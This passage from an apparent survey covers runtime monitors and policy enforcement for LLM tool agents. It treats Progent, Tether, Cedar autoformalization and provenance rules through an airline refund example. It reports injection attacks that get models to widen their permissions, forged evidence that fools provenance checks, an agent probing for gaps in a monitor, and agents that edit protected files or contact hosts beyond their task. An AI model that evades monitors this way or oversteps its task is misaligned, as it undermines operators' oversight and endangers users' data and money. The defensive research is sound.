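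The 2009 paper illustrates both modes with a smart home. When a fire breaks out, the manager switches strictly, so it immediately stops applying its everyday lighting rules. If somebody asks for the holiday settings during the fire, the manager switches loosely and keeps applying the fire rules until the fire is out.

PobSAM's governing policies specify what a manager must do, whereas F1 and F2 limit what an agent may do. The airline can still use the model by treating each proposed tool call as an event and releasing or blocking that call as the monitor's action.

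### A fraud alert between the cancellation and the refund

An obvious choice for φ is that no refund is outstanding. In loose mode, P1 still applies to the refund for booking 17, so the agent pays it and restricted mode begins. The airline would have to block new cancellations during the transition, or the agent might always owe another refund and never reach restricted mode. Khakpour and colleagues impose a similar limit on a drone that relays messages. Before taking on a new role, the drone delivers the messages it already has but accepts no new ones.

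In strict mode, the same φ leads to a deadlock because the monitor waits until no refund is outstanding while holding back the call that would pay the refund. The airline needs a different φ, such as "no payment is in progress". Once that is true, restricted mode begins and F2 applies.

The two versions of PobSAM also treat a refund call made during a strict transition differently. In the 2009 version the manager ignores the call, and in the 2011 version it postpones it:

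| Mode | φ | Rule that applies to the refund | What happens to the refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| loose | no refund is outstanding | P1 | The agent pays it before the mode changes. |
| strict, 2009 | no payment is in progress | F2 | The call is lost. The agent has to propose it again with an approval. |
| strict, 2011 | no payment is in progress | F2 | The call waits in the queue, then needs an approval. |

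Strict mode is probably better for a fraud alert, because loose mode lets the agent pay the refunds that the alert should stop. If the alert names particular bookings, the airline could apply the new rules only to those and let the agent refund the rest.

Neither version keeps a list of outstanding obligations. Suppose the airline wrote O1 as a governing policy ("after cancel(r), refund r") and included it in both configurations. It could still lose the refund, because the cancellation that triggers the policy happened before the new configuration took over. The set D of outstanding refunds therefore has to be kept outside the configurations so that it survives the switch.

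A manager in the 2011 model starts an adaptation only after finishing the actions that earlier events triggered. If one policy had the action "cancel(r), then refund(r)", the manager would send both messages before reacting to an alert. An LLM agent chooses its calls one at a time, so the airline would need the combined tool from the shield example to get the same effect.

### What the model lets engineers prove

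Khakpour and colleagues define every step a manager can take in each of its modes, which makes exact comparisons possible. They give algebraic rules for showing that two policies, configurations or managers are behaviourally equivalent. Equivalent managers send the same sequences of messages, so an engineer can replace one with the other without affecting the actors. In their example, a surveying drone breaks down during a rescue, and the equivalence test identifies another drone that can replace it.

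The engineer can compare policies separately, without building a model of the whole system. This is useful because a manager can receive new configurations while it runs. It can also delete old configurations that it is not using.

For the airline, an equivalence proof could confirm that a tidied-up set of monitor rules behaves the same as the old set. It would not show that either set is good, since two equivalent managers could both lose the passenger's refund. The proof also needs explicit policies to compare, so it covers the monitor's rules but not a language model acting as the manager.

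### Keeping what the monitor has observed

The simplest way to change a monitor's specification is to stop the monitor and start a new one, but the new one has no information about the session so far. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to change the specification without losing that information.

Their example is a network of sensors on a patient's body. When a central hub requests data, the thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that. The monitor represents this requirement as an automaton whose current state shows which reply is due. A late reply moves the automaton to an error state.

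Suppose somebody adds a glucose sensor while the monitor is waiting for the pulse. A restarted monitor would wait for the next measuring cycle to begin and leave the current one unchecked. Carwehl and colleagues instead add a third waiting state to the automaton and leave the current state where it is. They define five kinds of change:

| Change | What happens to the current state |
| --- | --- |
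| a new time limit | It stays, but a shorter limit may cause an immediate violation. |
| a different event in place of an old one | It stays. |
| an extra reply at the end | It stays. |
| one reply fewer | It stays, unless the monitor was waiting for that reply. It then moves to the next waiting state. |
| no fixed order of replies | Each reply gets its own automaton, which waits only if that reply is still missing. |

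The instruction to change the automaton joins the same queue as the events. The monitor checks events ahead of the instruction against the old requirement and events behind it against the new one, so it never checks an event against a partly changed requirement.

The researchers timed this on an Arduino Mega, a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of working memory. A change took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 milliseconds for deleting the automaton and building a new one. An LLM agent often needs seconds to choose its next action, so saving four milliseconds hardly matters, and keeping the state is the more important benefit.

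The monitor also classified 180 generated traces correctly, but the requirements did not change during those tests. Carwehl and colleagues point out that no reference exists for the right verdict when a requirement changes partway through a trace, so they could only demonstrate such changes on examples. A person decides when and how a requirement has changed.

For the airline, a restart would cause opposite errors for F1 and O1. F1's monitor would lose S, the set of bookings that have not flown, and block a legitimate cancellation. The agent could fix this error by checking again. O1's monitor would lose D and let the session close with the passenger unpaid.

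Sometimes the stored state lacks information that the new rule needs. If the airline introduces the one-hour limit on F1's check mid-session, S contains booking numbers but no times. A monitor that keeps the full trace, as Agent-C does, can work out the missing times. Otherwise, the safe option is to require new checks.

### Testing whether a change adds permissions

So far, people have written all the configurations in advance. A language model can also propose new rules in response to what the agent finds out, and then the monitor must recognise dangerous proposals. The refinement test compares the calls that the old and new rules allow.

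Let A(G) be the set of calls that a rule set G allows. A new set G′ is no more permissive than G if

A(G′) ⊆ A(G)

In other words, there is no call that G′ allows and G denies. A solver can search for such a call:

∃c: allowed(G′, c) ∧ ¬allowed(G, c)

If such a call exists, the change is a widening, and the solver returns the call. Otherwise, the change is a narrowing or makes no difference.

Suppose a passenger has bookings 17 and 18, and the agent may at first refund either of them up to £200. The agent then learns that the passenger wants to cancel only booking 17, which cost £120, and the model proposes G₁. Later, a message mentions booking 71, and the model proposes G₂:

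| Rule set | Allows refund(r, x) if |
| --- | --- |
| G₀ | r is 17 or 18, and x ≤ 200 |
| G₁ | r is 17, and x ≤ 120 |
| G₂ | r is 17 or 71, and x ≤ 100 |

For the change from G₀ to G₁, the solver has to satisfy

r = 17 ∧ x ≤ 120 ∧ ¬(r ∈ {17, 18} ∧ x ≤ 200)

This is impossible, because any refund of at most £120 on booking 17 was already within the old limits. The change is a narrowing.

For the change from G₁ to G₂, the formula is

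r ∈ {17, 71} ∧ x ≤ 100 ∧ ¬(r = 17 ∧ x ≤ 120)

The solver can return r = 71 and x = 50. G₂ therefore widens the permissions, even though it lowers the maximum refund.

The test works well for rules that compare numbers and look up values in lists. If a solver can't handle complicated text patterns in time, the monitor should treat the change as a widening. For rules about history, the test must compare traces instead of single calls. Limiting F1's check to the last hour, for example, is a narrowing because every trace that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. A program can always determine whether this holds for finite automata, but not for every pair of formulas in first-order temporal logic.

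### Who may approve a change

A monitor can accept narrowings automatically, because any number of them in a row stays within the initial permissions:

A(Gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(G₁) ⊆ A(G₀)

Like the proof for blocking monitors, this result holds whatever the model proposes and whoever influences it. Even if a malicious booking note determines every update, the agent cannot gain a permission that G₀ did not include.

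A change that widens the agent's permissions needs approval from a person or from a rule with higher authority. For example, the airline might have a standing rule that adds any booking listed in its own database under the passenger's verified identity. Returning from restricted to normal mode also widens the agent's permissions. The airline could authorise A2, which lifts the restriction when the queue is long, but the model could not introduce such a rule by itself.

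This arrangement offers little protection if the initial rules are too broad. Suppose a payment agent is initially allowed to send money to any account, and an injected instruction gets the model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The change is accepted because it narrows the rules, even though it blocks every legitimate payment and still allows payments to the attacker.

Narrowing can also stop the agent from meeting an obligation. The switch from P1 to F2 is a narrowing, since restricted mode allows only some of the refunds that normal mode allows. The monitor would accept the switch automatically, and the agent could then no longer satisfy O1 without an approval. A new limit of £100 would cause the same problem if the agent already owed a passenger £120.

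Before a narrowing takes effect, the monitor can check whether the new rules still allow every refund in D. This takes one evaluation per refund, but covers only refunds the agent already owes. The airline would have to recompute the shield to find out whether the new rules could trap the agent later. If an urgent narrowing fails the check, the monitor can still apply it and refer the blocked refunds to a person.

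### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) divides authority in this way for LLM agents. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The system applies higher-priority rules first, puts prohibitions ahead of permissions of equal priority, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent can try something else.

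Developers write generic rules for every task, such as a ban on deleting a hospital's database. A language model writes the rules for the current task and updates them as follows:

1. At the start, the model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the initial rules. It has not yet seen any text from outside, and Progent assumes that the user is honest.
2. After a tool call, the model decides whether the rules may need an update. It sees the call but not the result, so an attacker's text in the result cannot influence this decision.
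3. If an update may be needed, the model sees the result and writes new task rules. It cannot change the generic ones.
4. A solver classifies the update. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and sends a widening to an approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple without giving the account number. The initial rules allow transfers to any recipient. Once a trusted tool returns Apple's account number, Progent limits transfers to that account. In another example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to a blog. The initial rules do not permit the agent to read the blog, so allowing it to do so widens the rules.

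A later revision added the solver check in step 4. The first version let the model widen the rules by default, which Shi and colleagues acknowledged gave up formal guarantees. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The new check prevents this from happening unnoticed, but an approver can still accept a bad widening of the rules.

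On AgentDojo, the revised Progent reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on its ordinary tasks. The researchers obtained this result with an approver that accepted every widening, to imitate a careless user. It therefore measures how well the language model wrote the rules, not how well the approval step worked. They also compared other settings:

| Setting | Narrowing | Widening | Successful attacks |
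| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no updates | never applied | never applied | most of the four, but fewer than with no defence |
| refuse widenings | automatic | refused | fewest of the automatic settings |
| accept everything | automatic | accepted | 1.0% |
| human review | automatic | reviewed | 0% |

Updating the rules made the agent safer than keeping them fixed, even when the approver accepted every widening. Narrowing evidently removed enough unnecessary permissions to outweigh the bad widenings. The 0% for human review is a best case, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who rejects every malicious address and never allows unrestricted transfers. Only 6% of updates were widenings, so a real reviewer would have few decisions to make, though more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's might produce more widenings.

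The researchers also attacked the update process directly, for instance with text telling the model to allow all tools. In the first version, this raised the attack success rate from 2.2% to 4.0%, and in the revised version the increase was again small. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

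Progent controls tool calls but not what the agent writes in its answers. The researchers left two AgentDojo attacks out of the experiments. These attacks persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, and a rule about tool calls cannot distinguish that choice from an ordinary one. Progent's rules do not include obligations, so the experiments could not show how often narrowing the rules leaves an agent unable to finish something it has to do.

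### Adaptation managers written by a language model

A language model can also write the program that makes the changes. In *Feedback-based Automated Verification in Vibe Coding of CAS Adaptation*, Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano write adaptation managers in Python for a simple game. The manager assigns villagers to farm, recruit others or attack a dragon, and has 30 turns to kill it. The researchers ran each manager from several starting positions, checked its behaviour against a list of constraints, and sent the model a report of any violations. They stopped after ten rounds if none had succeeded.

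The constraints use a temporal operator that counts. The formula ◇ⁿₜ φ means that φ is true at least n times in the next t steps, so

◇¹₁₅ |Attack| ≥ 1

requires at least one villager to attack within the first 15 turns. The airline could write O1 in a similar way:

cancel(r) ⇒ ◇¹_MAX refund(r)

MAX is the number of steps left in the run. The checker marks such a requirement as pending and tracks it until the agent meets it or runs out of time, much as the airline's monitor does with D.

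The researchers ran six combinations of prompt and feedback ten times each. In most runs, the model produced a manager that passed every check within a few rounds. The kind of feedback made little difference if the original prompt already listed the constraints, but detailed reports of violations worked best if it did not. When told only that its win rate was 0%, the model sometimes kept producing nearly the same program.

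In a second simulation, drones protected fields from birds. GPT-5 nano often failed at this harder task, so the researchers also used GPT-5 mini. When only the managers that passed the checks are counted, birds damaged a median of 6.9% of the fields, compared with 7.0% under a manager that the researchers wrote by hand.

These checks are tests rather than proofs, because each run covers one sequence of events, whereas PRISM considers every outcome in its model when it checks a rule list. The published examples of starting positions also fix the random numbers, so repeating a run from the same position gives the dragon the same random outcomes. The same tests provided feedback for improving a manager and determined whether it was acceptable, so passing them is weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

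Some early managers met all the constraints and still lost the game. They recruited the required three warriors, but too slowly to kill the dragon. Töpfer and colleagues then added the constraint on early attacks and a starting position without warriors. After that, every manager that passed also won.

An airline that tested a generated manager in simulated sessions could miss a similar mistake. If the manager emptied D when it switched to restricted mode, the tests would reveal the mistake only if they included a session in which the fraud alert came between the cancellation and the refund.

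## Turning written policies and raw events into something a checker can use

The checks so far started from rules in formal notation and events already sorted into types such as cancel(r). An airline instead has a policy written in English and software that records its agent's raw calls and commands. Even a monitor that has been proved correct will enforce the wrong rule if somebody translates F1 wrongly, and it will not apply F1 to a cancellation that reaches it under an unrecognised name.

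### From a policy document to Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline in which language models translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules:

1. A conventional program generates a schema from the tool descriptions. The schema lists the actions that exist and the fields a rule may refer to, with their types.
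2. A language model (Gemini 3 Pro in the experiments) writes candidate rules.
3. A "hard critic" built from Cedar's own tools checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It sends errors back to the model, which gets up to three retries.
4. A "soft critic", which consists of two further language model calls, judges whether the rules match the original text.

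Only the third step gives formal results. It would catch a rule about a tool the airline doesn't have, or one that compares a booking number with a true-or-false value. It can't determine whether "within 24 hours" means 24 hours after booking or 24 hours before departure, because both versions are valid Cedar. The soft critic uses the English text, but it may misinterpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the rule. Someone who knows the policy has to settle such questions.

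Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, but Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules, using GPT-5.2 and a hazard analysis, and had coded checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl's group fed the same policy into their pipeline and replayed recorded runs through the resulting Cedar rules.

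They report that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 manual checks, but they don't say how many of the 88 rules are covered. The total is also unclear, because a comment in the published Cedar files gives a count of 56 items in eight sections rather than 88 rules. Four of those sections have no Cedar rules. They deal with matters such as how the agent presents itself and words its clinical reasoning, which only a program that judges free text could check.

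Claude Opus 4.7 also transcribed some Cedar rules from the source code of the tool server that Hong and colleagues had built, such as which coding system a prescription must use for drugs. Of the 29 prohibitions that fired during the replays, 15 came from the policy and 14 from this code.

The researchers cite how often Cedar blocked runs as evidence of wider coverage. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, it blocked 57.7%, while Hong and colleagues had counted 23.0% as unsafe under their 23 rules. But rules that block too much also produce a high figure. On ordinary tasks, the agents tried to change a medical record in 259 runs across the three test conditions, and Cedar blocked 253 of them. The two prohibitions triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity, and the user to confirm, before any change. Users probably had little opportunity to confirm in the recorded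 runs, in which case these rules would block harmless and harmful changes alike. The study did not measure how many legitimate tasks the rules would have stopped.

### A rule that is consistent, verified and wrong

The medical policy tells the agent to ask whether a new entry is intended when it would duplicate an earlier one. Slightly simplified, the Cedar rule is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
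when { context.session.current_call_is_duplicate };
```

If a nurse takes a patient's temperature twice, gets the same reading, and confirms that both belong in the record, the policy allows the second entry but the rule blocks it. Yet the rule is valid Cedar, the schema declares the field it uses, and it can't contradict the other prohibitions, because any number of prohibitions can apply at once. According to a comment in the file, the pipeline's developers accepted a complete ban because the recorded runs contain no such confirmations.

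Two other rules depart from the policy less obviously:

| Policy | Cedar rule | What gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve only what is needed. | Block searches that ask for more than 50 records. | a search for 50 records that nobody needs |
| Do not backdate an entry unless the user asks for it. | Without such a request, block entries dated on another day. | an entry with a false time on the same day |

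An earlier version of another rule contradicted the policy by blocking urgent orders even when the user had asked for one. A revision fixed this.

Finding such mistakes with example traces takes little effort. For each clause of its policy, the airline could write one trace the monitor should allow and one it should block, before anybody looks at the formulas. A trace with two confirmed temperature readings would have exposed the duplicate rule. A handful of examples can't prove a rule right, but people who know the policy can write them without learning Cedar.

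### Soteria's authoring record

He and colleagues also had a language model draft the rules for Soteria, their plan verifier. A person then inspected every tool contract and formula, wrote the missing ones, and checked the policy clause by clause to make sure that each rule about changing data had at least one formula if a trace of tool calls could reveal a violation. This took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. It produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon, which the agents could reuse for every task in that domain.

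That is little work for a policy that governs thousands of sessions, but the rules still needed corrections during the later audit. A clause-by-clause review can show that each clause has a formula, but not that the formula is right, as the airline's compensation rule showed. So an airline should expect to correct its rules after seeing what agents do under them, and to repeat its proofs each time.

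### Where the facts in a rule come from

A correct formula can still give the wrong result if the facts it uses are wrong. A separate program sets the field `current_call_is_duplicate` by comparing each proposed entry with earlier ones. It also searches the messages for expressions such as "rush" and "asap" to determine whether a user has asked for an urgent order. Cedar's tools can confirm that these fields exist, but not that the program fills them in correctly.

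The type of an action can be just as uncertain. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their keyword script on 54 tool names they had labelled by hand, it classified 47 (87.0%) exactly right. They also replayed the AgentDojo recordings against the same formulas with four assignments of tools to classes, and the share of benign runs that set off a rule ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

An airline with a dozen narrow tools can avoid this by assigning each tool a type by hand. That doesn't work for an agent with a command line. The command `python report.py` might read one spreadsheet or upload the customer database, and you can't tell which from its name. Even reading the script may not be enough, because a program can work out file names and addresses as it runs. Running the script to check could cause the damage the monitor is supposed to prevent.

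### Running a command in a disposable copy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, let the command run where its changes don't yet count. Their monitor, also called Tether, handles each command as follows:

1. It starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the existing files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file, read it or connect to another computer. A local proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
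3. It translates these records into a sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. It checks the actions against the policy.
5. If the policy allows all of them, it commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

System calls reveal that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the second contains anything from the first. Tether assumes that it does:

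| Files the program has read | What it does next | Action that Tether infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | writes to a file | write |
| one | writes to another file | copy |
| several | writes to another file | combine |
| one or more | prints output for the agent | read, for each file |

These assumptions sometimes block harmless commands, but they make it less likely that Tether overlooks a real flow of data.

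Unlike a changed file, a network request can't be taken back once it has left the machine, so Tether checks everything the command has done so far before it forwards each request. A refund payment also takes effect outside the machine, on a bank's computers that have no disposable copy, so the airline couldn't use this method for its refund tool. The monitor has to decide from the proposed call.

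### Labels that follow the data

Tether gives every file a label, and the policy refers to the labels. For confidentiality there are four, in ascending order: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the label of the agent's context, which is Public at the start. The sign ⊔ means "the higher of the two". Leaving out the labels of folders, the main rules are:

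| Action | New label |
| --- | --- |
| copy file s to file d | σ(d) := σ(s) |
| combine files s₁ and s₂ into d | σ(d) := σ(s₁) ⊔ σ(s₂) |
| show file s to the agent | T := T ⊔ σ(s) |
| write text from the agent to file d | σ(d) := σ(d) ⊔ T |

In the paper's example, a company lets its agent upload status reports to GitHub but wants its inventory to stay inside the company. The inventory is in `servers.csv`, which has the label Sensitive, while `report.txt` starts as Public. A simplified rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent proposes three commands:

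| Command | Inferred action | σ(report.txt) before | Verdict | σ(report.txt) after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Send `report.txt` to GitHub. | upload | Public | allow | Public |
| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt`. | copy | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Send `report.txt` to GitHub. | upload | Sensitive | block | Sensitive |

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a check based only on the proposed command would treat them alike. The second command is harmless in itself, because the data stays on the company's machine. If the inventory were copied through several intermediate files, each copy would get the label too, and the same rule would block the upload.

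A monitor that stores only past events has to reconstruct this chain. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls but can't refer to themselves. Such a rule has to spell out every chain of copies. With m kinds of action that copy data and chains of up to k steps, the number of patterns is

m + m² + … + mᵏ

Three kinds of action and up to four steps give 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them covers a five-step sequence. FORGE's rules don't have this limit, but FORGE needs a description in advance of what each tool does with its inputs.

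Copying a file doesn't raise T, because the model hasn't seen the contents, so after command 2 the agent can still upload a different, public file. If the agent displays the inventory, T becomes Sensitive, and the full policy blocks every later upload to an outside host, including harmless ones, because nobody can tell which of the model's words depend on what it read. The policy has no action that lowers T again. In the case of the passenger under investigation, labels would therefore be no more selective than a ban on all messages once the model had read the lookup result.

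Somebody also has to assign the first labels. In the researchers' policy, a file is Public if no labelling rule mentions it. If the company forgot to label `servers.csv`, Tether would allow all three commands.

### What Tether blocked, and what lay outside the test

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the benign runs, an agent did only its assigned task. In the adversarial ones, it also pursued a harmful side task. All runs shared one set of policy rules, while the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts depended on the task. For comparison, the researchers tested Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command:

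| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: false positives | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether stopped all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 benign runs. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected system file, often while installing software, although this wasn't part of the task. In 7, it had contacted a host not named in the task. The researchers consider these 57 blocks correct, and a company with the same policy might agree. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if the agent doesn't need their contents.

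These figures cover only runs that Tether can model. The researchers excluded runs that they could not replay faithfully, for instance because they could not imitate an outside service. They also excluded runs with background processes or database queries, whose effects Tether doesn't yet track, and attacks recognisable only from their content, such as a harmful change to code that the agent was allowed to edit. Of the excluded runs that they could replay, they estimate that 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena need someone or something to judge the content. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but would also block legitimate uses.

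The selection of attacks favours Tether because it excludes those for which a language model's judgement would be most useful. Even so, Auto Mode with the written policy raised fewer false alarms than Tether on LinuxArena. Tether's scores may also be somewhat inflated because the researchers refined the shared policy on benchmark traces. They didn't use the side tasks to set labels and permissions, but a company that wrote its policy without such traces should expect more mistakes at first.

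### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. Sistla and colleagues prove two sets of results.

The first set applies to every policy written in the language. A permissive rule can't override another rule's refusal, and a policy can't bypass another policy that it declares as required. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged.

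The second set concerns the policy from the experiments, which has 24 rules and such long lists of exceptions that a gap would be hard to spot by reading them. The researchers state seven short guarantees and prove that the policy satisfies them for every sequence of abstract actions, however long. One guarantee is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that Sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step.

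A person can check seven guarantees more easily than 24 rules, although the guarantees could also fail to match what the company wants. The proofs also start from the abstract actions, so they assume that Tether has inferred those correctly:

| Part | Reason to rely on it |
| --- | --- |
| the policy language | Lean proofs |
| the experimental policy | Lean proofs of the seven guarantees |
| the translation of system calls into actions | tests |
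| the first labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts | human judgement |
| the operating system kernel, call tracing, temporary file layer and network proxy | trust |
| Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime | trust |

The researchers tested the translation in two ways. First, a program generated series of file operations with known data flow, ran them by randomly chosen methods, and compared Tether's final labels and verdict with the correct ones. Second, an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get around the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps it had found. Another model discarded any action outside Tether's scope, so the 0% applies only to actions within that scope. Ten tasks are too few to conclude that no gaps remain, and the early versions had gaps that the Lean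 proofs could not have revealed.

Tether can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the imitation services used in the experiments. The tracing program also slowed the tests considerably.

### Evidence that an outsider can write

Some rules depend on a value's provenance (where it came from). Examples are the known-payee rule from the replay study and F2's requirement for a supervisor's approval. These rules give no protection if untrusted text can supply the evidence that they were met.

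Kekatos and colleagues found that attacker-controlled text could make an unknown recipient look familiar in 94% to 99% of the runs that their provenance rules would otherwise have flagged. This worked because the monitor classified evidence by its format, which an attacker can imitate.

Their remedy is to accept a value only if it is part of the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. Slightly simplified, the definition of a known payee p becomes:

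known(p) ↔ ∃t. ⧫ (lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p))

The sign ○ means "at the next point in the trace". The condition holds if the agent called a lookup tool t at some earlier point and the result that came immediately afterward contained p. An entry that looks familiar but isn't a response to a call no longer counts as evidence. This change removed the weakness for every variant the researchers tested. The rules still detected the same number of successful attacks and fired in the same number of benign runs.

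The weak and strong definitions give identical results on ordinary recordings, so anyone evaluating a monitor needs a test with an adversary to tell them apart.

Binding a value to a lookup proves which tool returned it but not who wrote it. When the airline's agent looks up booking 17, the result may include both a payment status set by the airline and a note typed by the passenger. Both are part of a genuine result, but only the payment status should count as evidence. The monitor therefore needs a record of which fields outsiders can fill in. Tether handles this with a second kind of label, Trusted or Untrusted, which follows data from file to file as its confidentiality labels do. Neither binding nor labeling helps if an attacker controls the lookup tool.

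Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions. A trusted contact should have existed before the session began, an approval should name the exact recipient and amount, and a new recipient should require explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the recordings lack the necessary information.

### Twelve fields for every event

To make such rules testable, the researchers list twelve fields that an agent's software should record for every event. An approved refund by the airline's agent might produce this entry:

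| Field | Example | Use in the airline's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | 14:05 on 3 March | the one-hour limit on F1's check |
| `actor` | booking agent 2 | telling several agents apart |
| `tool` | `pay_customer` | finding the raw call again |
| `action` | refund | matching the call to P1, F2 and O1 |
| `object` | booking 17 | keeping bookings 17 and 71 apart |
| `recipient` | the card used for the purchase | rules about known payees |
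| `source` | the payment record that a lookup returned | provenance of the card number |
| `approval_id` | approval 204 | F2's approval |
| `session_id` | session 31 | O1's deadline |
| `state_before` | restricted mode, refund owed | choosing between P1 and F2 |
| `state_after` | restricted mode, nothing owed | confirming that O1 is satisfied |
| `trust_domain` | the airline's payment system | separating the airline's data from passengers' text |

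The three attack collections in the replay study record tools, actions, and some objects and recipients. A recipient is identifiable in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC chains and 5.8% of R-Judge records. All three collections lack times, session numbers, states before and after an action, and trust domains. Recording all this should take little effort, because the software that passes on a tool call has the information at that moment.

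The airline would need at least one more field, because none of the twelve is explicitly an amount. A monitor with only these entries could not enforce a £100 limit or check that an approval for £50 matches the refund. An empty `approval_id` is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the agent didn't ask for approval or that the system gave nobody an opportunity to approve.

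## What blocking costs and what the agent does next

If the monitor blocks the refund for booking 17 after a fraud alert, the cancellation is half finished and the agent is still running. It may propose the same refund again, ask for approval, or offer a travel voucher of the same value, which F2 doesn't cover.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents do after a monitor blocks a tool call. The monitor checks each call against rules written in Lean. They ran it on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When the monitor gave no reason for a block, the agent repeated the identical call in 30% of cases.

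### Five responses to a blocked refund

A monitor's guarantee survives any response in which every further call passes through the monitor. The responses differ more in how likely the passenger is to get the money:

| Response | What happens to the refund for booking 17 | What happens to the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent | It stays unpaid until staff deal with it. | F2 holds. O1 fails if the session closes. |
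| Return the reason | The agent can ask for approval and try again. | It holds if the monitor checks every retry. |
| Substitute a safe call | No change to the arguments supplies the missing approval. | It holds if the monitor checks the substitute. |
| Undo earlier steps | The agent tries to restore the booking instead. | It holds if the monitor checks each undo step, but earlier violations remain. |
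| Ask a person | A supervisor approves or refuses it. | It holds if an approval covers only what the rules say it covers. |

Stopping works best when the agent hasn't changed anything yet, such as when it swaps two digits and the monitor blocks cancel(71). If the agent stops after a cancellation, the airline's staff would also need the list of outstanding refunds.

Telling agents why an action was blocked helped somewhat in the tests by Sankar and colleagues. Identical repeats fell from 30% to 22% of blocks. With reasons, agents went on to meet the missing requirement and complete 9.1% of blocked actions, compared with 5.5% without reasons. They completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor, 68.9% with unexplained blocks and 70.9% with reasons. Each task ran only once per setting, and the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

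Agents also need a limit on retries, and *OSGuard* (2026) sets a fixed number. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that uses up its retries gets a permanent block, and a person receives an alert with the full history. A verified plan, such as Soteria's, can provide alternatives before that happens.

#### Substituting a permitted call

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that tries to repair blocked calls. Given a call with arguments x, it looks for new arguments x′ that satisfy

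x′ ∈ C ∧ EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

C is a list of up to 32 candidates, EditOK defines which edits preserve the user's intent, and D is the monitor's decision. Lean checks a proof that the rules allow x′. The proof applies only to the state in which the program found the repair, so the monitor must check the new call again before releasing it.

Most of the 1,613 blocks that came from the rules needed something other than new arguments:

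| What the agent needed | Blocks |
| --- | --- |
| different argument values | 252 |
| one of its own tools instead of a tool on the customer's device | 534 |
| an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| the customer's approval | 185 |
| nothing, because it had already done the action | 191 |
| nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

The program found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the edit changed the refund to go to the original payment method. The researchers ran the program on recordings of blocked calls, so no agent received an edit, and we don't know how many more tasks would have succeeded if agents had.

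For the airline, cancel(17) might be a permitted substitute for cancel(71), but the monitor can't use F1 to determine which booking the passenger meant. Whoever writes EditOK has to account for such cases, or the monitor could cancel the wrong booking without breaking a rule.

#### Undoing the cancellation

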